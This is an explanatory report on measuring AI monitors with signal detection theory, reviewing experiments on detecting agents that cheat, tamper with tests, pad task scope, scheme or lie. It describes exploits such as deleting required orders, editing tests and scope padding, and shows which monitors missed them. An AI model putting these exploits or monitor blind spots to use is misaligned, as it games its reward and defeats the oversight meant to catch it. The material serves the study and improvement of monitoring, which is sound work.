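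Discrimination and threshold are also hard to measure from ordinary work when cheating is rare. If 1% of runs are misaligned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 runs will see about ten misaligned ones. If the reviewer flags 60% of the misaligned runs and 10% of the honest ones, the 95% interval for d′ is ±0.79, which is wider than the improvement most training could plausibly produce. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the ten misaligned runs, so reading more honest ones would barely narrow the interval.

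Developers can get around this by slipping runs with known answers into the reviewers' normal workload. But if half of the runs are misaligned, reviewers will notice and flag more. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.53 might get 78% hits and 22% false alarms on a balanced test, but only 41% hits and 4% false alarms in a job where cheating is rare. If the runs are equally hard and the reviewer equally alert, the d′ measured on the test could still apply to the job, but the hit rate would not.

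This makes it hard to judge training by its immediate results. A course full of cheating agents may lower reviewers' thresholds for a while, and months of reading honest runs may raise them again. A gain in discrimination could last longer, but reviewers can also forget what they learned. According to Leder and colleagues, the effects of the misinformation games can fade quickly without practice. A second test some weeks later, given during normal work and including both runs known to be misaligned and runs known to be honest, would show which part of the improvement had lasted.

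## Rewording an AI monitor's instructions or changing what it sees

A developer can change an AI monitor's verdicts without training it, by rewording its instructions, showing it more or less of each run, or changing a setting such as temperature. These changes are easy to make and leave the monitor's weights (the internal parameters that training adjusts) fixed. In the experiments below, they more often changed how readily the monitor flagged runs than how well it told cheating from honest work.

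### A task where cheating and failing earn the same score

For *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kaushik Kezendirane built a sandbox in which an agent checks four orders against delivery records. The agent's visible score is the share of orders on its submitted list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by dropping a required order from the list or by marking an order complete without checking it.

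An honest agent that makes mistakes can get the same score. In one illustration with six orders, three agents each score 100% although each does only half of the required work correctly. The first processes all six orders but makes errors in three. The second processes three and marks all six complete. The third processes three and deletes the other three from its list.

A program labels each run by replaying it in a fresh copy of the sandbox and checking for the two forbidden actions. It then undoes any cheating in the final state and recalculates the score. The score drops to 50% for the second and third agents and stays at 100% for the first, where there is nothing to undo. The labels are independent of the monitor because no human or AI model has to judge what the agent intended, but they can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

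Kezendirane ran a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, 60 times without encouraging it to cheat. It attempted one of the two cheats in 14 runs, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in nine. He left out the other two runs, which had another kind of exploit. In 29 of the honest failures, the score was higher than the real progress, as it is after successful cheating. The only honest runs he used to calculate AUC were these 29, which are the hardest for a monitor.

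### Two prompts for the same monitor

Kezendirane gave the monitors two main prompts. The checklist prompt limits manipulation to the two known cheats and tells the monitor to list any instances before giving a suspicion score. The two-question prompt, described earlier, has separate questions about task completion and manipulation, and defines manipulation by its effect on the score. A manipulation score of 0.5 or more counts as a flag.

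One monitor was Llama 3.1 8B, the same model as the agent, and another was Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both read the complete log of the agent's actions and notes on what each action changed. The values of d′ and c below use the log-linear correction because one false-alarm rate is zero.

| Monitor and prompt | Cheating runs flagged | Matched honest failures flagged | d′ | c | Reported AUC |
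|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, two-question | 4 of 14 | 0 of 29 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B, checklist | 13 of 14 | 15 of 29 | 1.24 | −0.66 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, two-question | 9 of 14 | 1 of 29 | 1.99 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemini, checklist | 6 of 14 | 1 of 29 | 1.48 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Switching Llama from the two-question prompt to the checklist more than tripled its hits, but also led it to flag half of the matched honest failures. The criterion fell by 1.99, with a 95% interval of about ±0.83, so the checklist clearly made Llama flag more readily.

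It is much less clear whether either prompt improved discrimination. The two-question prompt has the higher d′, but the checklist has the higher AUC. The two measures also conflict for Gemini's prompts.

The prompt alone didn't determine how strict Llama was, either. With the two-question prompt, it flagged none of the 35 honest failures in these runs, but 48 of 162 (30%) in a later experiment with a different agent and a slightly altered task. A developer who had chosen that prompt for its lack of false alarms would have been misled by the first result.

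### Why d′ and AUC disagree

Llama's AUC depended on its threshold, although AUC shouldn't. Its verdicts alone, without its suspicion scores, reproduce the reported AUCs almost exactly. The 14 cheating runs and 29 matched honest failures form 406 pairs. With the two-question prompt, Llama flagged four cheating runs and no honest failures, so it ranked 4 × 29 = 116 pairs correctly and tied on the other 290. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 261/406, or 0.64, which is the reported figure. The same calculation gives 0.71 for the checklist, against a reported 0.70.

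So Llama's scores contained hardly any information beyond its yes/no verdicts. Small models often give coarse scores, and with an early version of the prompt, Llama scored all 90 pilot judgments at 0.8. Llama's AUC is therefore close to the one-point AUC described earlier, which changes with the threshold and heavily penalizes a very strict monitor. Muschelli (2019) warns in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* that such figures can mislead.

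With the two-question prompt, Gemini's verdicts alone would give an AUC of 0.80, which matches the reported AUC. With the checklist, the verdicts alone would give 0.70, but the reported AUC is 0.84. Many of the cheating runs that Gemini passed must therefore have scored higher than the honest failures it passed. A threshold below 0.5 might have caught several of these cheating runs with few extra false alarms. Here d′ misses some of the monitor's discrimination because it uses only the verdicts at 0.5.

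The values of d′ have a different weakness, since they assume equally wide curves. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* compared d′ with d_a in 11 sets of data on human vision. On average d′ was 29% higher than a d_a calculated from confidence ratings, and the overestimate was larger for people with stricter criteria. The same thing could be flattering Llama's strict prompt:

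| Width of the cheating curve relative to the honest one | d_a, two-question prompt | d_a, checklist prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.60 | 1.24 |
| 1.2 times | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 1.5 times | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| 2 times | 0.68 | 1.60 |

If the cheating distribution is only 1.2 times as wide as the honest one, both prompts lie on the same ROC curve and differ only in threshold. That is probably the simplest explanation for the two results, though two points aren't enough to confirm it.

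There are also far too few runs to tell which prompt discriminates better. If Llama had flagged one matched honest failure instead of none with the two-question prompt, its d′ would have been 1.12 and the order of the two prompts would have reversed. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* gives a standard error of 0.50 for a d′ of 1.13 measured on 14 signal and 14 noise trials, so the 95% interval spans about two standard deviations. The difference of 0.36 between Llama's prompts has a 95% interval of about ±1.7 if the two estimates are independent, or about ±1.2 if they have a correlation of 0.5, as they might because both prompts judged the same runs. Detecting a true difference of 0.36 with 80% probability would take more than 900 runs of each kind for each prompt.

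The evidence that Gemini discriminates better than Llama is stronger, though not conclusive. With the same two-question prompt, Gemini flagged every cheating run that Llama flagged and five more, with one extra false alarm. Under the equal-width model, loosening Llama's threshold to allow that extra false alarm should raise its hit rate to about 48%, compared with 63% for Gemini after correction. Gemini also caught between six and 11 of the 14 cheating runs, with at most three false alarms out of 35, under both prompts and whether or not it saw the notes on what each action had changed. The two models differ in size, training data and design, so it is hard to say which of these mattered.

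A program with two fixed rules did better than either model, catching all 14 cheating runs with one false alarm. That result was close to guaranteed, because Kezendirane used the same rules to define cheating attempts. A monitor is more useful for cheating that nobody has written a rule for.

### An exploit that neither prompt named

To test this, Kezendirane scripted runs with a third kind of cheating, called scope padding. An agent that has finished two of its four required orders scores 50%. If it adds two irrelevant orders to its list and completes them properly, its score rises to 67% (four of six), although it has made no further progress on its task.

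Gemini flagged none of the first five padding runs and none of 25 more in a follow-up, whichever prompt it had. In 82 of its 100 explanations in the follow-up, it mentioned the extra work on orders outside the task but treated that work as harmless or as a sign of an unfinished job. This was consistent with the checklist prompt, under which only two actions counted, but not with the two-question prompt, because padding fits its definition of manipulation exactly. Gemini described the action without identifying its effect on the score.

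Lowering the threshold slightly wouldn't have helped, because Gemini's suspicion scores for the first five padding runs were all 0.10 or less. In the follow-up, with the two-question prompt and only the action log, Gemini flagged seven of 25 honest runs that had a similar amount of unfinished work. The resulting d′ of −1.5 means it flagged honest runs more often than cheating ones.

With the checklist prompt and the log, Llama, the weaker monitor, flagged all 25 padding runs and none of the 25 honest ones, for a corrected d′ of 4.1. But all 25 of its explanations wrongly described the agent as removing required orders from its list, when it had added irrelevant ones. Llama seems to have reacted to any change in the list and misread an addition as a removal.

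This accidental skill may not carry over to other runs. All the padding runs came from one script, so the 25 successes are closer to one success repeated than to 25 independent ones. The monitor might well flag an honest agent that had a good reason to add an order. d′ measures how well the verdicts match the labels on a particular set of runs, so a monitor can score highly for a bad reason if that reason happens to separate the runs in the test. Reading a sample of the monitor's explanations takes little effort and can show whether this has happened.

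### More evidence for the monitor

The same experiment also tested the notes on what each action had changed. They listed each order the agent removed from its list and the evidence it had recorded before marking an order complete. These facts nearly give away the answer, so they should have improved discrimination a great deal. This table includes all 35 honest failures, so some values differ slightly from those above.

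| Monitor and prompt | Log only: hits, false alarms | With notes: hits, false alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, checklist | 10 of 14, 10 of 35 | 13 of 14, 20 of 35 | 1.07, then 1.11 | 0.01, then −0.73 |
| Gemini, two-question | 11 of 14, 3 of 35 | 9 of 14, 1 of 35 | 2.03, then 2.07 | 0.28, then 0.70 |
| Gemini, checklist | 10 of 14, 1 of 35 | 6 of 14, 1 of 35 | 2.26, then 1.56 | 0.60, then 0.95 |

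The notes made Llama flag more runs, cheating or not, and made Gemini flag fewer. In the first two rows, d′ hardly changed. In the third it fell, but with only 14 cheating runs, that could easily be chance. Neither monitor showed any sign of using the near-decisive evidence to tell the runs apart. On the padding runs, Llama's hits stayed at 25 of 25 with the notes, but its false alarms rose from 0 to 15 of 25.

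### When the agent says it has checked its work

Monitors often read an agent's own account of what it did, which tends to include assurances that the agent checked everything. Many people worry that these assurances will fool an AI reviewer. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with five AI overseers (models that check another model's work). The overseers accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, so they were looking for mistakes rather than deception, but the same question about thresholds applies.

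In one of the 19 tasks, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The overseer sees four restaurants, seven excerpts from real customer reviews and a recommendation. The right answer is Le Sel. The wrong one is Chateau West, which is too expensive, and one excerpt complains about an "$80 substandard meal" there. Every wrong recommendation breaks one requirement, and the overseer can always see the evidence against it.

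Chen and colleagues varied the account that came with the recommendation. Every overseer judged each recommendation with no account, with a four-step summary, with a longer walk-through that declared each requirement satisfied, and with a still longer version that added a specific claim to have rechecked one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, that was the requirement it broke, so the claim was false. The researchers analyzed 4,551 judgments.

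The table combines results from all five overseers when the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described. A hit means an overseer rejected a wrong recommendation, and a false alarm means it rejected a correct one.

| Account of the work | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
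| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with an extra claim of checking | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The assurances made overseers reject more of the correct recommendations and didn't fool them into accepting bad ones. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so for every 1,000 that an overseer reviewed, a detailed account would prevent about seven misses and cause about 105 false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

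Chen and colleagues think the claims of checking, not the extra length, cause this, partly because false alarms stopped rising between the detailed account and the longest one. That is suggestive, but false alarms could also have stopped rising because the effect of length levels off.

### Did discrimination really stay the same?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the overseers' criterion without changing d′. The rise in false alarms is well established, but the claim about d′ is much weaker because the overseers missed almost nothing.

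The overseers missed 1.4% of wrong recommendations (about four in 285) with no account, and none with the detailed account. Between the two conditions, d′ rose by 0.24 from 2.42. If the overseers had caught those four with no account, d′ would have started at 3.20 and fallen by half a standard deviation. Assuming every judgment is independent, the 95% interval on the 0.24 rise is roughly ±1. The true interval is wider, because the judgments come from 19 tasks that each overseer saw several times.

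The pooled figures also conceal large differences. Working back from the published criteria and false-alarm rates gives these results for two of the overseers, comparing no account with the longest one:

| Overseer | Wrong recommendations caught | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 57 of 57, then 57 of 57 | 58%, then 96% | 2.19, then 0.67 | −1.29, then −2.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 of 57, then 57 of 57 | 37%, then 58% | 1.88, then 2.19 | −0.61, then −1.29 |

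Qwen's calculated d′ fell by 1.5, but that isn't reliable evidence that its discrimination got worse. A hit rate can't rise above 100%, so once an overseer catches everything, any increase in false alarms must lower the calculated d′. If Qwen's true d′ had stayed at 2.19, its hit rate would be above 99.99% at a false-alarm rate of 96%, and it would still be expected to catch 57 out of 57. The data are therefore consistent with either a pure change of threshold or a large loss of discrimination.

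Testing the overseers on harder mistakes would settle the question, because they would miss some of them. Chen and colleagues suggest testing hidden errors. They could also draw an ROC curve from the confidence ratings the overseers gave with each verdict. This might not work for Qwen, whose confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

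The effect of the accounts varied a lot by model. False alarms rose by 38 points for Qwen, 22 for MiniMax M2.5 and 21 for Gemma. They rose by 8 and 11 points for two Claude Opus models, but with so few tasks, chance could explain those increases. The two Claude models come from the same company and differ from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't show why they were more resistant. Because all five models are now old, a developer should test its own monitor instead of relying on these figures.

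### Labeling the evidence

Chen and colleagues then added the restaurant's name to each review excerpt and changed nothing else. With the longest account, this cut false alarms from 96% to 65% for Qwen, from 75% to 54% for MiniMax and from 58% to 30% for Gemma.

The overseers' stated reasons help explain why. Without the names, overseers said they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described in about 60% of wrongful rejections, and they never gave that reason once the names were included. Stated reasons can be false, as Llama's were for the padding runs, but here the false alarms also fell when the names were added.

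The names seem to have improved discrimination, though Chen and colleagues describe them as moving the criterion back toward neutral. Without the names, an overseer can't tell which restaurant was overpriced, and so whether the complaint counts against the recommendation. Right and wrong recommendations therefore look alike to it. Consistent with this, the calculated d′ rose from 0.67 to 2.01 for Qwen and from 2.19 to 2.90 for Gemma when the names were added, although perfect hit rates make these numbers as unreliable as the earlier ones.

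Even with the names, the longer accounts increased false alarms. Qwen's false alarm rate rose from 25% with no account to 65% with the longest, and Gemma's rose from 5% to 30%. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, the overseer's reason was that no review confirmed one of the requirements. A detailed list of claims may lead an overseer to require proof of each one.

A log that ties each test result or error message to the file and action that produced it might reduce false alarms from a monitor of AI agents. Leaving the agent's own assurances out of what the monitor reads might also reduce them, but the monitor then couldn't catch deception that consists of false assurances.

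### Instructions that act mainly on the threshold

Developers can move a model's threshold fairly well by telling it how common the target is. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked 12 open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% changed the threshold (c) by 1.19 on average and discrimination (d′) by only 0.14. Switching the order of the two possible answers in the prompt changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16.

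The size of the shift was hard to predict, however. Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% makes the odds that a text is AI-written 16 times as high, so an ideal judge would multiply its own odds by 16. One assistant-trained version of Google's Gemma 3 4B multiplied them by about 42,000, but by only about 270 when the prompt stated the share of human texts first. In a third of the comparisons, c didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares.

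Other instructions may not move the threshold much. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked language models whether using a tool would be wise, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose threshold they could measure well, 18 said yes less often than they should have. Nearly all of those tested still said yes too rarely when the researchers rephrased the question in five ways.

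Some of that reluctance had little to do with the evidence. When Dong and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, four of 16 models proved to be mostly biased toward the word "No". A developer can check a monitor for the same bias by asking in some trials whether the agent misbehaved and in others whether the agent was honest. If the monitor answers "No" too often to both questions, changing how it answers may work better than warning it to be more suspicious.

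Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion by steering, or adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. On a separate test of when to call a tool, steering lowered one model's criterion c from 0.39 to −0.13. The model called the tool in 55% of cases instead of 37%, and its accuracy fell by three points.

Changing the prompt can sometimes improve discrimination. When Laubrock put 16 correctly labeled examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in eight of 11 tests on short chat messages and in four of six on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped. The models could evidently already detect the relevant features, and the examples showed them which features went with which label in these texts. However, Gemma's assistant version still did worse than chance on the chat messages, with a d′ of −0.27. A monitor might benefit in the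 same way from worked examples of cheating and honest failure.

### Temperature as a supposed threshold control

Temperature looks like a threshold control. A language model scores every candidate for its next word before picking one, and temperature divides all the scores by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. Cacioli therefore compared temperature to the rewards experimenters use to make people's judgments stricter or looser without changing their eyesight or hearing.

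The criterion, c, moved as he expected. On one set of questions, the three models' values ranged from −2.9 to −2.5 at the lowest temperature and from −2.6 to −1.4 at the highest. But the rise in AUC described earlier was at least four times the maximum change he had allowed for, 0.016.

The analogy fails because a person in an experiment sees the same picture whatever the rewards are, while Cacioli's models produced the answers they were then judged on. At a higher temperature, a model often gives a different answer to the same question, and one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% across the temperatures tested. The correct and incorrect answers therefore differed between temperatures, whereas changing only the threshold would have left each item and its evidence the same.

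Cacioli's later paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), makes the rise in AUC look less certain. He reanalyzed mostly the same data after finding that his automatic grader had marked many correct answers wrong because they were long. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With better grading, the amount that confidence revealed about correctness stayed nearly constant between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for three of four models and rose clearly only for the fourth.

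The way Cacioli grouped the confidence scores, which were based on the probability of each word in an answer, may also have contributed to the original rise. The first analysis sorted them into 20 bins of equal width, fixed at a temperature of 1.0. At lower temperatures the scores bunch near the top, so more land in the same bin and count as ties, which lowers the AUC. His own checks found AUC robust to the choice of bins. But for one model at a temperature of 1.0, the first paper reports an AUC of 0.71, while an earlier version of the second, which used the same flawed grader but bins with equal numbers of answers, reports 0.86.

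The finding about unequal widths needs a similar correction. In the first paper, the slope of the z-ROC was below 1 for every model. In the second, it ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, so confidence varied more in correct answers than in wrong ones for some models, and clearly varied less for one. Most of this change appeared before he fixed the grading, so the bins are the more likely cause. A developer shouldn't use another model's slope when calculating d_a.

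For a monitor that simply answers "flag" or "pass", we can work out what temperature does. Let x be the monitor's preference for "flag" over "pass", measured in log-odds. At a temperature of zero, it flags every run for which x is positive. At temperature T, the probability of a flag is:

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

This is the same as adding random noise, scaled by T, to x and flagging if the total is positive. The threshold stays at zero, but the noise widens both curves, so they overlap more.

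Suppose the invented monitor gives 60% hits and 10% false alarms at a temperature of zero, and raising the temperature adds noise with the same variance as each of its curves. Its hit rate falls to 57% and its false-alarm rate rises to 18%. Its d′ drops from 1.53 to 1.09, and its c drops from 0.51 to 0.36. Loosening the threshold would also lower c, but it would raise the hit rate.

The same temperature adds more noise to some monitors than to others. Among the restaurant overseers running at a temperature of 0.7, Chen and colleagues found that one Claude Opus model gave inconsistent verdicts across three identical attempts in 1% of cases, while MiniMax did so in about 17%.

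## Optimizing and fine-tuning AI monitors

Besides rewording a prompt by hand, a developer with labeled runs can search many prompts for the one that scores best, adjust the monitor's weights, or train a small classifier on the monitored agent's internal activations. Any of these methods may teach the monitor to use new clues. They also set its threshold, often without anyone choosing it, because a monitor can learn the base rate of its training data, as in the earlier example.

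### What balanced training data does to the threshold

Misaligned runs are rare in real traffic, so researchers usually train monitors on data in which about half of the runs are misaligned. For a simple classifier, the effect of this choice follows from Bayes' rule. Let x stand for the features of a run, such as whether the agent edited a test file, and π for the share of training runs that are misaligned. Then:

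ln[P(misaligned | x) / P(honest | x)] = ln[p(x | misaligned) / p(x | honest)] + ln[π / (1 − π)]

The left side is the log-odds that the run is misaligned. The middle term is the evidence in the run, or how much more often these features occur in misaligned runs than in honest ones. The last term depends only on the training mix.

A logistic classifier models the left side as b + w·x, where w gives each feature a weight and the intercept b is the same for every run. If the evidence term is a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, the classifier is correctly specified and the training mix affects only b. The last term is ln 1 = 0 when half of the training runs are misaligned and ln(1/99) ≈ −4.6 when 1% are, so going from 50% to 1% lowers every run's log-odds by about 4.6.

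Because every run moves by the same amount, their order stays the same, and so do the ROC curve and the AUC. The hit rate at a fixed cut-off changes enormously. Here is a classifier with the invented monitor's d′ of 1.53, which flags a run when the estimated probability of misalignment exceeds 0.5:

| Misaligned share in training | Change in log-odds | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cut-off that restores the balanced verdicts |
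|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 25% | 1.4% | 0.10 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 1.3% | under 0.01% | 0.01 |

When the two curves are equally wide, moving one standard deviation along the evidence axis changes the log-odds by d′, so a change of 4.6 in log-odds moves the threshold by 4.6/1.53, or 3.0 standard deviations. Switching from the 1% mix to the balanced one would therefore raise the hit rate from 1.3% to 78% without improving the classifier's discrimination.

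Giving misaligned runs extra weight in training has the same effect as adding more of them. If each counts k times, the intercept of a correctly specified classifier rises by ln k. In *hacktrace*, for example, 20% of the training runs contain attempted cheating. Balancing the two classes makes each of these runs count about four times, which would raise the intercept by 1.4.

### When the shift is not so simple

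The derivation assumes that both mixes contain the same kind of misaligned runs. If a developer reaches 50% by adding runs in which it prompted a model to cheat, the evidence term changes too, and the classifier may learn to recognize prompted cheating.

The result also fails if no weighted sum of the features can express the evidence. The classifier can then only approximate the evidence, and it fits best where the training data are densest. Changing the mix of training data therefore changes w, which can change the ROC curve.

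Large networks depart further from the simple case because they learn the features as well as the weights on them, and the training mix can affect which features they learn. A network that can fit every run in its training data perfectly can push its training loss close to zero whatever the class weights are. Extra weight on misaligned runs may therefore have little lasting effect on its verdicts, depending on details such as when training stops. For a fine-tuned language model, ln 99 is only a rough guide to how far the threshold will move, and the developer has to measure the change in the ROC curve.

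Very unbalanced training data give the monitor few misaligned runs to learn from. If 1% of 2,000 runs are misaligned, it has only 20. Collecting more misaligned runs can improve discrimination simply by giving the monitor more examples. Discarding honest runs also balances the data, but it throws away information.

### Choosing a prompt and then fine-tuning

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper et al., 2026) compared several ways to optimize a monitor on the same data. The monitors looked for scheming, where an agent covertly pursues a misaligned goal while appearing to cooperate. Each monitor received the user's messages and the agent's actions and outputs, but not the agent's reasoning, and gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

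The researchers had AI models write 2,000 training runs, half of them scheming. For 1,000 of these, one model wrote the whole run and revised it until another model found it realistic. For the other 1,000, one model played the agent and another simulated its tools. The 7,500 test runs were more realistic, with agents running real code in isolated environments. In half of them, the agent had a hidden malicious task, and a program confirmed that the agent had completed it.

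Storf and colleagues measured partial AUC up to a 20% false-alarm rate, which is the average hit rate over that range. They tried 15 prompts on each of three commercial models and picked the best prompt-model pair using only the synthetic runs. The pairs chosen on the two halves of the synthetic data scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the test runs. Rewriting the best prompts by hand gave a significant further gain in only one case, and automatic prompt optimizers gave none.

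They then tested fine-tuning on an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6. Choosing the best of the 15 prompts raised its partial AUC by 0.19 over the untuned monitor. The fine-tuned version scored 0.907, which is inside the 95% interval for the best prompt (0.897 to 0.917). The gains varied a lot by test environment:

| Test environment | Untuned | Best prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench (command-line tasks) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
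| Infrastructure-as-Code (cloud setup) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (digital-assistant tasks) | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SHADE-Arena (long office tasks) | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| RogueEval (code that runs or tests AI models) | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

These scores are higher than they would be on the full test set because Kimi's test left out runs that were too long, including 45% of the SHADE-Arena runs.

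A gain of 0.19 means that the monitor caught 19 more of every 100 scheming runs at the same false-alarm rate, averaged over rates from 0% to 20%. Loosening the threshold can't produce this gain. But a developer whose reviewers can handle a false-alarm rate of only 1% would need to know the hit rate at 1%, not the average.

Some of the gain may also come from finer scores instead of better evidence. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, partial AUC was 0.27 for yes/no verdicts, 0.50 for the average of five yes/no verdicts, and 0.91 for scores from 1 to 10. Yes/no verdicts lower partial AUC for the same reason they lower full AUC. For the invented monitor at 80% hits and 25% false alarms, reporting only verdicts cuts partial AUC from about 0.55 to 0.32. A prompt that gets a monitor to use more of its scale could therefore raise partial AUC by breaking ties. The number of runs at each score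 would show how much this contributed to Kimi's gain.

### Why further optimization stalled

When Storf and colleagues edited a prompt to fix one kind of mistake, they often caused the opposite mistake elsewhere. They explain that telling the monitor to be more suspicious of one action makes it more suspicious of every run. In signal detection terms, such an edit mostly moves the threshold, and partial AUC does not depend on the threshold.

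Unrealistic training data don't seem to be the whole explanation. When the researchers chose and refined a prompt on 1,000 runs from the test environments, it scored 0.81, no better than the prompts chosen on synthetic data. They tried only one round of refinement, though.

The automatic optimizers used a different measure from the one used to evaluate them. They need a loss for each run, so the researchers counted a verdict as right if the score fell on the correct side of 5. The evaluation used partial AUC, which depends on how the monitor ranks the runs. An optimizer could therefore lower its loss by adding a point to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, or miss a change that improved the ranking without moving any score past 5. Storf and colleagues reply that hand-edited prompts, which they selected by partial AUC, reached the same plateau. That makes it less likely that the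 mismatch caused the plateau, but the optimizers' loss never directly rewarded a better ranking.

Fine-tuning had a similar weakness. The training examples used only two scores, 1 for honest runs and 10 for scheming ones. After 80 training steps at the highest learning rate, about 87% of the monitor's scores on held-out runs were 1 or 10, and its partial AUC had fallen sharply. The monitor had lost most of the intermediate scores it needed to rank uncertain runs. The researchers avoided this by training gently, and they describe the experiment as a lower bound on what fine-tuning can do.

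All these results apply only to successful sabotage. Storf and colleagues excluded about 49% of the runs with an assigned malicious task because the agent had not completed it. They could not tell whether the agent had tried and failed or had ignored the assignment, so excluding these runs kept the labels clean.

### Training on attempts or on successes

*hacktrace* shows how much researchers' handling of failed attempts matters. It contains 173,561 coding runs by the model Qwen3-8B, which had up to three turns to solve each problem. The model could edit the tests in some runs but only its solution in others. The prompts encouraged it to pass the tests by any means. GPT-5.4 labeled most of the runs, and a fixed rule labeled the rest.

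Each run has two labels. The attempt label is positive if the final code or tests show cheating, such as deleted tests or hard-coded answers. The success label also requires that the agent passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones. The researchers trained monitors on 375 problems and tested them on 315 others.

The table shows results for the attempt label. The AUC compares runs of the same problem. To measure the hit rates, the researchers set a threshold on half of the test problems and applied it to the other half.

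| Monitor | Within-problem AUC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a prompt and no training | 0.785 | 68% | 76% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.953 | 83% | 88% |
| CodeBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned | 0.969 | not reported | not reported |
| Classifier using 22 features of the code and tests | 0.985 | 75% | 94% |
| Agent's activations combined with those features | 0.997 | 99% | 99.9% |

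The trained monitors' advantage over the prompted model came almost entirely from runs with editable tests. The prompted model's AUC was 0.995 when the agent couldn't edit the tests, but 0.672 when it could. In the runs with editable tests, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the prompted model caught 6% of the cheating runs, compared with 98% for the combined monitor. This gap in discrimination is far too large for a difference in thresholds to explain. But the prompted model was small and used a single prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that the trained monitors would beat a strong modern monitor.

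The 22-feature classifier has a higher AUC than the word-frequency classifier and catches more cheating runs at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the word-frequency classifier catches more at 1%, so their ROC curves cross.

Scoring the monitors on the label they had not learned gave very different results. These AUCs are for runs with editable tests:

| Monitor | Learned attempts, scored on attempts | Learned successes, scored on successes | Learned successes, scored on attempts |
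|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned CodeBERT | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Activations averaged over the turn | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Activations at the most suspicious words | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

CodeBERT's 0.25 is well below chance. It scored the honest run higher than an attempted cheat on the same problem three times out of four. Training on success labels could cause this, because those labels mark most tampering as innocent. In the test set, only 333 of the 2,478 attempts with editable tests succeeded.

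Having fewer positive examples does not explain the reversal. The researchers trained two activation-based monitors on equal numbers of attempts and successes from the same problems. The versions trained to detect attempts did so with AUCs of 0.94 and 0.99, while the versions trained to detect successes had AUCs of 0.44 and 0.18 for detecting attempts. On problems where the agent could not edit the tests, the choice of label mattered much less.

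A developer who trained and tested the monitor only on successful cheats would see good discrimination and would not learn that it rates most failed cheats as less suspicious than honest work. Changing the threshold would not fix that ranking.

### Probes that detect lies and sabotage

The activation-based monitors in *hacktrace* are probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that the model itself has reason to believe are false. They used 163,016 training transcripts, exactly half of which contain such a falsehood. Most of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

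The researchers then used the probes to look for sabotage. Agents worked on ordinary tasks, and some also had a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers asked a question such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested. They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compared the probe's scores for the two, which cancels out anything the context adds equally to both scores.

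On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, and the strongest monitor that read only the agents' actions had 0.977. On BashArena, a set of command-line tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was much larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on Kimi K3.

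Hollinsworth and colleagues measured an advantage at a fixed false-alarm rate, but they set each threshold using the honest steps in the test itself. This treats the monitors equally, although a threshold chosen in advance might produce more or fewer false alarms. The comparison also leaves out the strongest commercial monitors, because their providers blocked too many requests.

The probes' AUC on SHADE-Arena also kept rising as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. This is a gain in AUC, not in the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

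Probes can also use evidence that the text does not contain. In one test, two fine-tuned models both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. Their transcripts had the same structure once the researchers removed the reasoning. A probe told the denials apart with an AUC of 0.995. With a threshold set on its training distribution, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. A text monitor cannot match this with any threshold, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from the other.

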